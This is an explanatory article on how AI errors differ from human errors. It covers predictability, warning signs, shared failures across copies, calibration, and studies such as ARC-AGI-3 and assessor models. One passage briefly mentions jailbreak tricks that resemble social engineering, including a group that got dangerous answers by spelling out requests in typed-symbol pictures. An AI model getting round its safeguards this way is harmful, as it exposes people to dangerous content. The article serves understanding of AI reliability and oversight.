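# How AI errors differ from human errors: predictability, visibility and shared failure

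## What does it mean to compare how AI systems and people err?

People usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with human professionals by error rate, the share of cases each gets wrong. For example, a program and a doctor read the same thousand scans, and whichever makes fewer mistakes is judged better. The error rate leaves out which cases went wrong, whether anything about the answers suggested they might be wrong, and whether others got the same cases wrong. Those facts make up an error profile, which can be very different for two workers or systems with the same error rate.

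In an invented example, an insurer has two claims assessors, a person named Ruth and a program. Each decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 1% wrong, or 100 claims. Eighty of Ruth's mistakes are among the 1,000 claims that any experienced colleague would recognize as difficult, because the policy is old or half the papers are missing. She hesitates over such files and writes "check this?" in the margin. When she gets a claim wrong, a colleague would usually have got it right. The program's mistakes can fall on any claim, including ones a trainee could settle. They look exactly like its 9,900 correct decisions, and every other copy of the program makes the same mistakes.

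Their supervisor has time to redo 1,000 files. If she redoes Ruth's awkward pile and her own second look is sound, she finds 80 of the 100 mistakes, and the notes in the margin may lead her to a few more. With the program, she has no reason to choose one set of 1,000 files over another, and she can expect to find ten mistakes. To find 80 she would have to redo 8,000 claims, which is most of the work the insurer bought the program to avoid. A second opinion is also more useful for checking Ruth, because a colleague will disagree with her on most of the files where she is wrong, while a second copy of the program will make all the same mistakes as the first. The program's one advantage is that if the supervisor finds a fault and the vendor can repair it, the repair reaches every copy, whereas advice to Ruth improves only her own work.

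Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text. They note that an accuracy score cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they also prefer predictable failures to rarer ones that come without warning. That preference is hard to dispute when both kinds of failure are equally common, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a surprising failure is still better than a predictable one if it is rare enough.

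Users also seem to react to which tasks a system fails, not just how many. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as "easy" than when it failed on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss found something similar.

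### The case for a difference in kind

The contrast between Ruth and the program draws heavily on an argument in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article, by computer security specialist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, is about how societies protect themselves against mistakes.

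Human mistakes, they argue, tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. These mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They are more common when people are tired or distracted. People also often admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus is likely to answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

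People have built institutions around mistakes of this sort. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers who do one task for too long start making errors. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments. Schneier and Sanders also mention double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so a slip in one entry makes the totals unequal, but the totals still match if the clerk writes the same wrong amount in both places. An appeal also helps only if the higher court doesn't share the lower court's mistake.

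On this account, the errors of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack the helpful features. They come at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly over everything the model has learned about. A model might be as likely to fail on a calculus question as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as confident when wrong as when right. So a manager who wants help with a business problem has to be sure both that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that it won't "forget what money is".

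The essay concedes a good deal. Small changes in the wording of a question can swing a model's answer wildly, but pollsters know that people do this too. Models lean towards familiar answers, such as a well-known place name when the right one is obscure, and that may resemble the human habit of saying whatever comes to mind first. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document, as a tired reader might. Even the tricks for getting a model to break its rules often look like ordinary social engineering, for instance pretending to be someone else. Others would fool nobody: one group got dangerous answers by spelling out its requests in pictures made of typed symbols. And people do sometimes make random, incomprehensible mistakes. Schneier and Sanders think this is rare, and that we tend to keep such people out of positions where they make decisions. (One reader of the essay replied,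 "Do we?")

Schneier and Sanders report no measurements, and their boldest claim, that AI errors are spread evenly, looks like the shakiest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a weaker word in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calling AI capabilities "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. The supervisor at the insurer can learn where a jagged system is weak, however odd the pattern, and focus her checks there, which she couldn't do if its errors were random.

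AI error profiles may change too quickly between generations of models for people to learn them. Ray Dillinger, an AI researcher with a long background in security, raised this objection in a comment on *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* on Schneier's blog. He argued that models trained two years apart make different mistakes in different proportions, so by the time people have adjusted to one generation's errors, the newest models make others. If he is right, any list of typical AI mistakes will soon be out of date, though the method of measuring them may still be useful.

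### Four claims in one

The statement "AI errors are different" combines several claims. Four are worth testing separately, because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the rest.

1. *AI errors are hard to anticipate.* The obvious reason would be difficulty mismatch, meaning failure on cases that people judge easy alongside success on cases they judge hard. To test the claim, show people a set of cases and ask which ones the system will get wrong. If they do about as well as they do when guessing about a human worker, the claim fails.
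2. *AI errors carry no outward signs.* An error cue is anything visible in the work, such as hesitation or untidiness, that suggests an answer may be wrong. Here the test is whether wrong answers differ from right ones in wording, finish or stated confidence.
3. *AI errors escape review.* This one is about the reviewers. Give them work with known errors in it and measure the catch rate, the share of errors they find before harm is done, then do the same with human errors.
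4. *AI errors are shared.* Run several copies, or several different models, on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

These properties can vary independently. A spreadsheet with last year's tax rate gives the same wrong answers on every computer in the company, yet anyone who knows about the rate can list the affected rows. A reviewer can miss an error with many warning signs through haste or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. She can also catch an error that has no signs by redoing the work from scratch.

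The evidence on a single claim, such as that models are equally sure of everything, can depend on what is measured. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones, which counts against the claim. But they also measured discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. On one of their two sets of tasks, discrimination had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. A system that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

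Schneier and Sanders do not make the fourth claim in their essay, which treats "the model" as a single mistake-maker. Bengio and colleagues raise it. They write that human professionals make mistakes too, but that AI failures cause distinct worries because they are novel, can happen at scale, are hard to predict and often come in confident-sounding prose that users trust too readily. They add that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, and that evidence of this from systems in actual use is still limited.

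### Models, copies and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and adds one to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that represent the strengths of connections inside the program. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights over huge amounts of text to improve the output. The developer can then load the finished weights onto any number of machines. Every running copy has the same weights, and therefore the same flaws left by training.

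Copies of the same system can still give different answers to the same question. Most systems choose each next piece of text by sampling, which means picking at random but with likelier pieces picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the likeliest piece and so give the same answer to the same question, but in practice it doesn't always. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with temperature at zero wherever the developer offered the setting, and the results still varied. They attributed this to things like rounding in the arithmetic and changing loads on the servers.

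They scored an agent's consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Five successes out of five give 1, as do five failures. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for every model they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Some of a model's mistakes are slips that another run would probably have avoided, while others come from its weights and are shared across nearly all runs. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the replies, which no human would put up with. This should help with slips, but it will mostly repeat mistakes that come from the weights. The program at the insurer made only mistakes of the second kind, whereas real systems make both.

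Researchers usually measure how often a model errs with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked against an answer key, but the key can be wrong. One of the two benchmarks in Rabanser and colleagues' study simulates an airline's customer service. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. The models looked more accurate and better calibrated on the cleaned set. If the key is faulty, an agent that confidently solves a task is recorded as both wrong and overconfident. This matters more for comparing error profiles than for getting a rough accuracy figure, because a faulty key produces apparent errors that look bizarre, with every good model failing confidently on the same easy case.

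### Independent and correlated errors

Two checkers err independently if knowing that one got a case wrong tells you nothing about whether the other did. Suppose both examine the same 10,000 cases and each gets 1% wrong. Under independence they are both wrong on 1% of 1% of the cases, which is one case:

| | Second checker right | Second checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker right** | 9,801 | 99 |
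| **First checker wrong** | 99 | 1 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, use a table of this form to compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two checkers' error rates and $b$ for the share of cases that both get wrong. Their formula for the correlation then comes down to

$$\rho = \frac{b - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

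The numerator is the share of cases where both fail minus the share expected if they failed independently. For the table above it is 0.0001 − 0.01 × 0.01, which is zero. If two copies always agreed, 9,900 cases would fall in the top left corner and 100 in the bottom right, and the correlation would be 1.

Values in between can mislead, because even a small correlation can greatly increase the number of joint failures. When both checkers have error rate $e$, the formula implies that they are both wrong on a share $e^2 + \rho e(1-e)$ of cases. At a 1% error rate, a correlation of 0.1 means about 11 joint failures in 10,000 cases, compared with one if the errors were uncorrelated. The same correlation multiplies joint failures more when individual errors are rarer.

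The gap widens with more than two checkers. Kuncheva and Whitaker imagine seven classifiers that each get 60 cases out of 100 right. If the seven are identical, they all fail on the same 40 cases, and a majority vote is right 60% of the time, no better than a single classifier. If they are independent, the majority is right about 71% of the time by the binomial formula, and all seven fail together on roughly one case in 600. The majority would do better still if the failures were spread evenly across the cases. The seven classifiers give 420 right answers in total, so an even spread would put at least four on every case, and the majority would never be wrong.

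By this arithmetic, Ruth's mistakes are unlikely to be both predictable and hers alone. They are predictable because they fall on awkward files, but a colleague with the same training will find the same files awkward. If both of them process all 10,000 claims, each gets 8% of the 1,000 awkward ones wrong, and luck alone decides who errs on any given file, they will both be wrong on about six claims. If their errors were independent across all 10,000 claims, that number would be about one. The features that let a supervisor predict where one person will fail tend to make other people fail there too, so a worker who errs only on hard cases and always errs alone is somewhat unrealistic.

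## Do AI systems fail on cases that look easy to people?

To test for difficulty mismatch, researchers need to measure what people find easy. They can ask people to guess how many others would fail on a case, or have people attempt the cases and count the failures. The guesses matter more for supervision, because supervisors decide what to skip by how easy it looks. But the counts are more reliable, because nearly everyone fails some questions that look simple.

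### Larger models and easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. These were OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models, and the BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within some distance of another, answered science questions, and edited text such as conference schedules. Each task was given in 15 natural wordings. The researchers used people's guesses to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the number is roughly the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

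On almost every task, the models did worse as the questions got harder for people. This counts against the idea Schneier and Sanders put forward the following year, that AI errors are spread evenly. But the models had almost no range of easy questions on which a user could simply trust them. The one exception was GPT-4 on the science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

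Zhou and colleagues describe a user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers and starts treating it as a calculator. The model then fails on "Add 3913 and 92", but gets the sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". The researchers suspect that the pattern comes from what developers were aiming for. A correct answer to a hard question raises a benchmark total as much as a correct answer to an easy one, and training data had come to include more difficult material.

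Some of these failures on easy questions may be less strange than they sound. All three of the paper's sample geography questions have a difficulty above 90, including one about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, so even the easier questions in that set may be hard for most people. The study also left out models that use tools, such as a calculator, and models that reason at length before answering, though most leading systems now do both.

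### Error consistency

Doing worse on harder questions is a loose resemblance, because two workers could both do so and still fail on different questions at every level of difficulty. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore compared people and image-recognition networks picture by picture, using a measure called error consistency.

It starts from $c_{obs}$, the share of cases on which two workers are either both right or both wrong. Some of that agreement comes from accuracy alone, since two workers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and they fail independently, they will agree on a share

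$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the cases. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the room left above it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each gets 90 right. By chance they would both be right on 81 scans and both wrong on one, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.82. If they agree on 82 scans, $\kappa$ is therefore zero. If five of each radiologist's ten mistakes fall on the same scans, they are both right on 85 and both wrong on five, so they agree on 90 and $\kappa$ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If all ten mistakes coincide, $\kappa$ is 1.

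When both workers have the same error rate, as here, $\kappa$ equals the correlation $\rho$ in Kuncheva and Whitaker's formula. When their accuracies differ, $\kappa$ can't reach 1. If one radiologist reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and another reads 70 correctly, they must disagree on at least 20, so $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.41. A low $\kappa$ may therefore be partly due to one worker being much better than the other.

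In the experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Both people and networks make few errors on ordinary photographs, which leaves little to compare, so Geirhos and colleagues mostly used altered pictures. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

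On these mixed pictures, error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but was 0.07, hardly above chance, between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network whose design was inspired by the primate visual system, came no closer to people than ResNet-50 did. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.71 with each other. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors on the silhouettes, but not on the line drawings or the mixed pictures.

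These results are about unusual pictures and networks that are now very old, but they still give a realistic standard for comparison. People disagree a good deal about which pictures are hard, so a system with perfectly human-like errors would score about 0.33 with a person on this test, far below 1.

### Dutch word puzzles

A set of word puzzles allows the same calculation for recent language models. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents 200 test puzzles, each with three clues to different senses of one Dutch word. One answer is *advocaat*, which is the surname of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three native speakers tried each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right.

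The table shows how often three of the models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them. Gemma 3 27B is a Google model that anyone can download. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model from April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model from July 2026, run at its highest reasoning setting.

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
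|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Newer models also made fewer errors on the easiest puzzles, in contrast to what Zhou and colleagues saw in older models. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the error rate on puzzles that everyone solved fell from 21% to 5%, a larger proportional drop than on puzzles that nobody solved. Reasoning seems to account for part of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off got 13% of those easy puzzles wrong.

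Van Noord and Voors don't calculate error consistency, but it can be worked out from their counts. Between two people it is about 0.33, which happens to match the figure for the mixed pictures. Three of the models had an overall accuracy close to that of people, which avoids the problem of the cap. Their error consistency with a person is about 0.27 for GPT-4.1, 0.26 for its predecessor GPT-4o, and 0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna (from the same family as Sol) with reasoning off. All three are much nearer to the human figure than ResNet-50 was, although some of that must be due to the task.

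People and language models have reason to struggle with the same vocabulary puzzles, because both will probably miss a word they have rarely encountered. The study measured how common each answer was in a large collection of Dutch news. The rank correlation between this frequency and success was 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for the people, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Views of the related Wikipedia pages also correlated with success, at 0.25 for models and 0.28 for people. These correlations are modest, so familiarity leaves most of the difficulty unexplained for both groups.

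### Failures with a pattern of their own

Language models can fail at spelling puzzles that most people solve. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word-finding puzzles that people had also played. More than 80% of human players found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed both words 98% of the time. Both words have doubled consonants, which the models probably miss because they process text in chunks and don't have direct access to the individual letters. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar across models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of similarity at different levels of detail.

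People wouldn't guess from their own experience that "loll" is a hard word for an AI system, but someone who has seen a few of these failures can guess what the next ones will look like. Sometimes a specialist might even have expected the pattern. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models' few errors were concentrated in questions about knowledge that is still changing and questions that required Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability in light of new evidence).

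Human disagreement seems to be a poor guide to model errors, at least in marking schoolwork. Hardy's meta-analysis of automated short-answer scoring, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well a model's marks matched theirs. The estimate was near zero with wide uncertainty, so there may still be a link. Human markers can also disagree because the marking instructions are vague rather than because the question is hard. A model's own difficulty ratings may be no better as a guide. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), misleading details in economics exam problems did the most damage on the problems that the models rated easy.

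### Errors that depend on the model and the prompt

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would help a supervisor only as far as AI errors depend on the case. They may depend just as much on the model she uses and how she words the request. Hardy and Kim (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Knowledge without Wisdom*.

Hardy and Kim gave transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons to 16 language models, using three styles of prompt. The models rated aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with students' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. They compared each rating, from models and experts alike, with an estimate of how much that teacher's students had gained in test scores over the year, and treated the squared difference as the error. They then examined what made the error larger or smaller. For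 the experts, the possible sources were the aspect of teaching, the lesson, the rater, and combinations of these. For the models, the model and the prompt replaced the rater.

Among the experts, the aspect of teaching being rated explained 34% of the variation in error, and particular pairings of aspect and lesson explained another 25%. So 59% of the variation did not depend on who was rating, compared with 15% for the models. Much of the rest of the models' variation came from combinations, such as a particular model rating a particular aspect of a particular lesson (19%) or a particular model with a particular prompt on a particular lesson (14%). The choice of model on its own explained 7% and the choice of prompt 2%, so the models' errors did not come from one bad model or prompt.

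If this holds more widely, a list of difficult cases would be less useful for checking a model than for checking a person. However, Hardy and Kim warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable in absolute terms. The main analysis covered only four aspects of teaching, so the models' share for the aspect alone is very uncertain and could plausibly be anything from 1% to 62%. When they took account of whether ratings were too high or too low and added three more aspects, the models' combined share more than doubled to about 38%, but it was still below the experts' share, which rose to about 81%.

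Under this definition of error, an expert could judge a teacher's handling of behaviour perfectly and still count as wrong, because behaviour in one lesson is a weak predictor of a year's progress in mathematics. The definition ties such errors to the aspect of teaching being judged, so the 59% shouldn't be read as the share of expert mistakes that fall on hard cases.

The models' errors were partly systematic. Different models often erred in the same direction on the same aspect of the same lesson, though by different amounts.

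### How fast a gap can close

The most direct test is a set of problems designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes several such sets under the name ARC-AGI. In the original puzzles, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score of any leading model at launch was 0.5%.

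The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by 24 July. The same model scored 97.5% on the original grid puzzles, so its near-perfect results on one kind of easy puzzle did not carry over to the next.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because each came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is neutral between developers and allows like-for-like comparison between models. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model has in view during a long task.

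The best like-for-like score rose from almost zero to more than 60% in about six months. The other 37 points came from a change in the software around the model, which suggests that many of the remaining failures came more from losing track of a long game than from failing to understand it. These gains fit Dillinger's objection that AI errors change faster than people can learn them. But ARC-AGI is famous, so developers have good reason to work on it. An easy case that a claims program gets wrong and that appears in no benchmark will probably get much less attention.

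### People fail on easy cases too

If failing on easy cases makes an error alien, then many human errors are alien too. A pharmacist who has filled the same prescription a thousand times can still pick up the bottle next to the right one. Visual illusions fool people who know how they work. Most readers stumble over "The old man the boat", which means that old people crew the boat, though every word is simple.

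Models, like people, have trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misinterpret them at first. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures by difficulty and found that larger models came closer to the human ranking. The main remaining difference was that garden-path sentences were harder for the models than the other structures were. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) also found that larger models matched people better on which sentences were hard. Both results cover only the narrow area of sentence processing.

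A fair test would compare a model's failures on easy cases with those of another person. The Dutch puzzles allow this. When two of the three people had solved a puzzle, the third failed on it 24% of the time. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, which were about as accurate overall as the people, the corresponding figures are 24%, 26% and 31%. So at the same level of accuracy, the models failed on easy-looking puzzles about as often as another person did, or somewhat more often. (These were volunteers doing puzzles. A professional handling routine files would presumably fail on far fewer than 24%, and there the comparison could come out worse for the models.)

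### Random, alien or human

The evidence shows that AI errors are not random. In language tasks, much of what makes a case hard for people also makes it hard for models, and the recent models in the Dutch study fail much less often on the easy cases than older ones did. Models also have failures with causes that people don't share, such as the doubled consonants, and these follow their own patterns. The evidence doesn't establish that AI errors in general are becoming human-like, because the best support for that comes from words and sentences, where models learned from text that people wrote.

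A supervisor who rechecked the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved, about a fifth of the total, would cover roughly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors. Checking the same number at random would cover about a fifth of them. Targeting the puzzles that people find hard therefore helps, but much less than in the invented case of Ruth, whose awkward files were a tenth of her work and contained 80% of her mistakes.

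## Can anyone predict which cases an AI system will get wrong?

How hard a case is for people is only one guide to where a model will fail. The supervisor at the insurer could also go by what she has seen the program do, buy a second program that forecasts the first one's mistakes, or look for signals in the program itself, such as its estimate of how likely it is to get a claim right. Researchers have tried all of these.

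### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the program decides 10,000 claims and gets 1% of them wrong. Before it starts, a predictor flags 5% of the claims as risky, and 60 of the 100 failures turn out to be among them:

| | Program wrong | Program right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 9,460 | 9,500 |

If the supervisor redoes the 500 flagged claims correctly, she finds 60 mistakes, compared with about five in a random 500. Still, only about one flagged claim in eight is wrong, and another 40 mistakes are in claims that weren't flagged.

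The flags are useful because the predictor has good discrimination, which researchers usually measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random case that the system got right than to a random case that it got wrong, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

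If the risk scores of right and wrong claims form two bell curves of equal width, the predictor in the example has an AUROC of about 0.92. On the same assumption, weaker predictors would catch far fewer of the 100 failures with their 500 flags:

| AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 55 |

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability, compare each group's average forecast with its actual success rate, and average the gaps. A predictor that gave every eventual success a 95% chance and every eventual failure a 90% chance would rank the cases perfectly but be badly calibrated, because its probabilities for the failures would be far too high. Anyone with a record of past results can correct this fairly easily by rescaling the probabilities. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't help a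 predictor that ranks them badly. A supervisor with time for 500 claims mainly needs a good ranking, but she also needs well-calibrated probabilities to decide whether 500 is enough.

### People's guesses

People usually try a system on a few questions and decide from the answers what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such decisions the human generalization function. It maps a question and the model's answer to a person's new belief about whether the model would get some other question right.

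In an online survey, each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to produce a change.

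The changes followed regular patterns. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict whether someone's estimate would change, using the two questions and whether the first answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81. It predicted that people would change their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People reconsider whether an AI system can handle a question on metabolism after it gets a chemistry question wrong, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change their estimate of its arithmetic.

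This way of generalizing can make a better model perform worse in use. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of the user's questions to $f$ that are question $x$. The accuracy the user gets is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

A model that can do everything its rival can, and more, may still be right less often in use, because users choose different questions for different models. It could never score lower on a benchmark, where every model gets the same questions. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, so the user, who realizes this, gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics will give it questions in all three subjects.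 If she asks equally many in each, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time, while the first is always right.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them against the beliefs people would have formed after seeing one answer. For each question the score, before rescaling to run from 0 to 1, was

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b$ is the person's belief that it would be right, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. A given $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ that threshold is 50%, and with $\alpha = 99$ it is 99%. At the 50% threshold GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while the best was 0.392, from a much weaker model called Alpaca.

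This reversal is thin evidence that better models invite more misplaced trust. The gap of 0.013 could easily be noise, since the scores rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. For every model, the figures imply that people would give it roughly a 60% chance of answering even those questions correctly, which is more striking than the gap. Nobody in the survey had to predict a human's mistakes, so the results can't show whether AI errors are harder to foresee than a colleague's.

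People have done no better in other tests. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecasting challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than random guessing would. It also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found the failures of a software-writing agent similarly hard to anticipate.

### Assessor models

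A program can analyze far more of a model's past answers than a person will. An assessor is a separate model trained on thousands of questions that another model has already answered, each marked right or wrong. It then estimates the chance that the other model will answer a new question correctly. It doesn't need the other model's answer to do this, so it can flag a likely error before that model runs.

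PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores a language model together with an assessor, which predicts whether the model will answer each question correctly. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails, because constant failure is easy to predict. The pair's main score is the share of questions the assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on those questions within a chosen limit.

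Pacchiardi and colleagues began with 492 pairs, each combining one of 41 language models with one of 12 fairly simple assessors, which used the text of a question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a large question set, and tested them on another part. Most assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. When at most 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the best pairs could still accept a good share of the questions, as might be expected when the best language model got 75% of them right without any filtering. The accepted share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%. An insurer that wanted at most 1% errors among unchecked claims would therefore have had to check nearly all of them.

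The researchers then tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks not used in the training. The accepted shares were even lower. Different pairs also performed best, so a buyer who had chosen the best pair on the first test might have made a poor choice for the second.

### General ability scales

Those assessors had only the text of a question to go on. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave theirs ratings of what each question requires. (Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of failures on easy questions.) The method has five steps:

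1. *Write the scales.* There are 18, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Ten easy sums need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give ten chances to slip.
2. *Rate the questions.* A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's. A puzzle about someone's false belief may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
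3. *Measure the models.* The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. *Compare the two profiles.* Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands too much on the second scale.
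5. *Train an assessor.* For finer forecasts, the researchers gave the ratings to a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, and trained it on each model's record. They added a nineteenth rating for how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question can be answered by luck.

The researchers compared this assessor with two others. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a Llama language model trained to read the question and predict success. The table gives the AUROC, with the average calibration error in brackets. The researchers withheld whole tasks from the assessor's training for "new tasks", and whole benchmarks for "new benchmarks".

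| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Question text, read by Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

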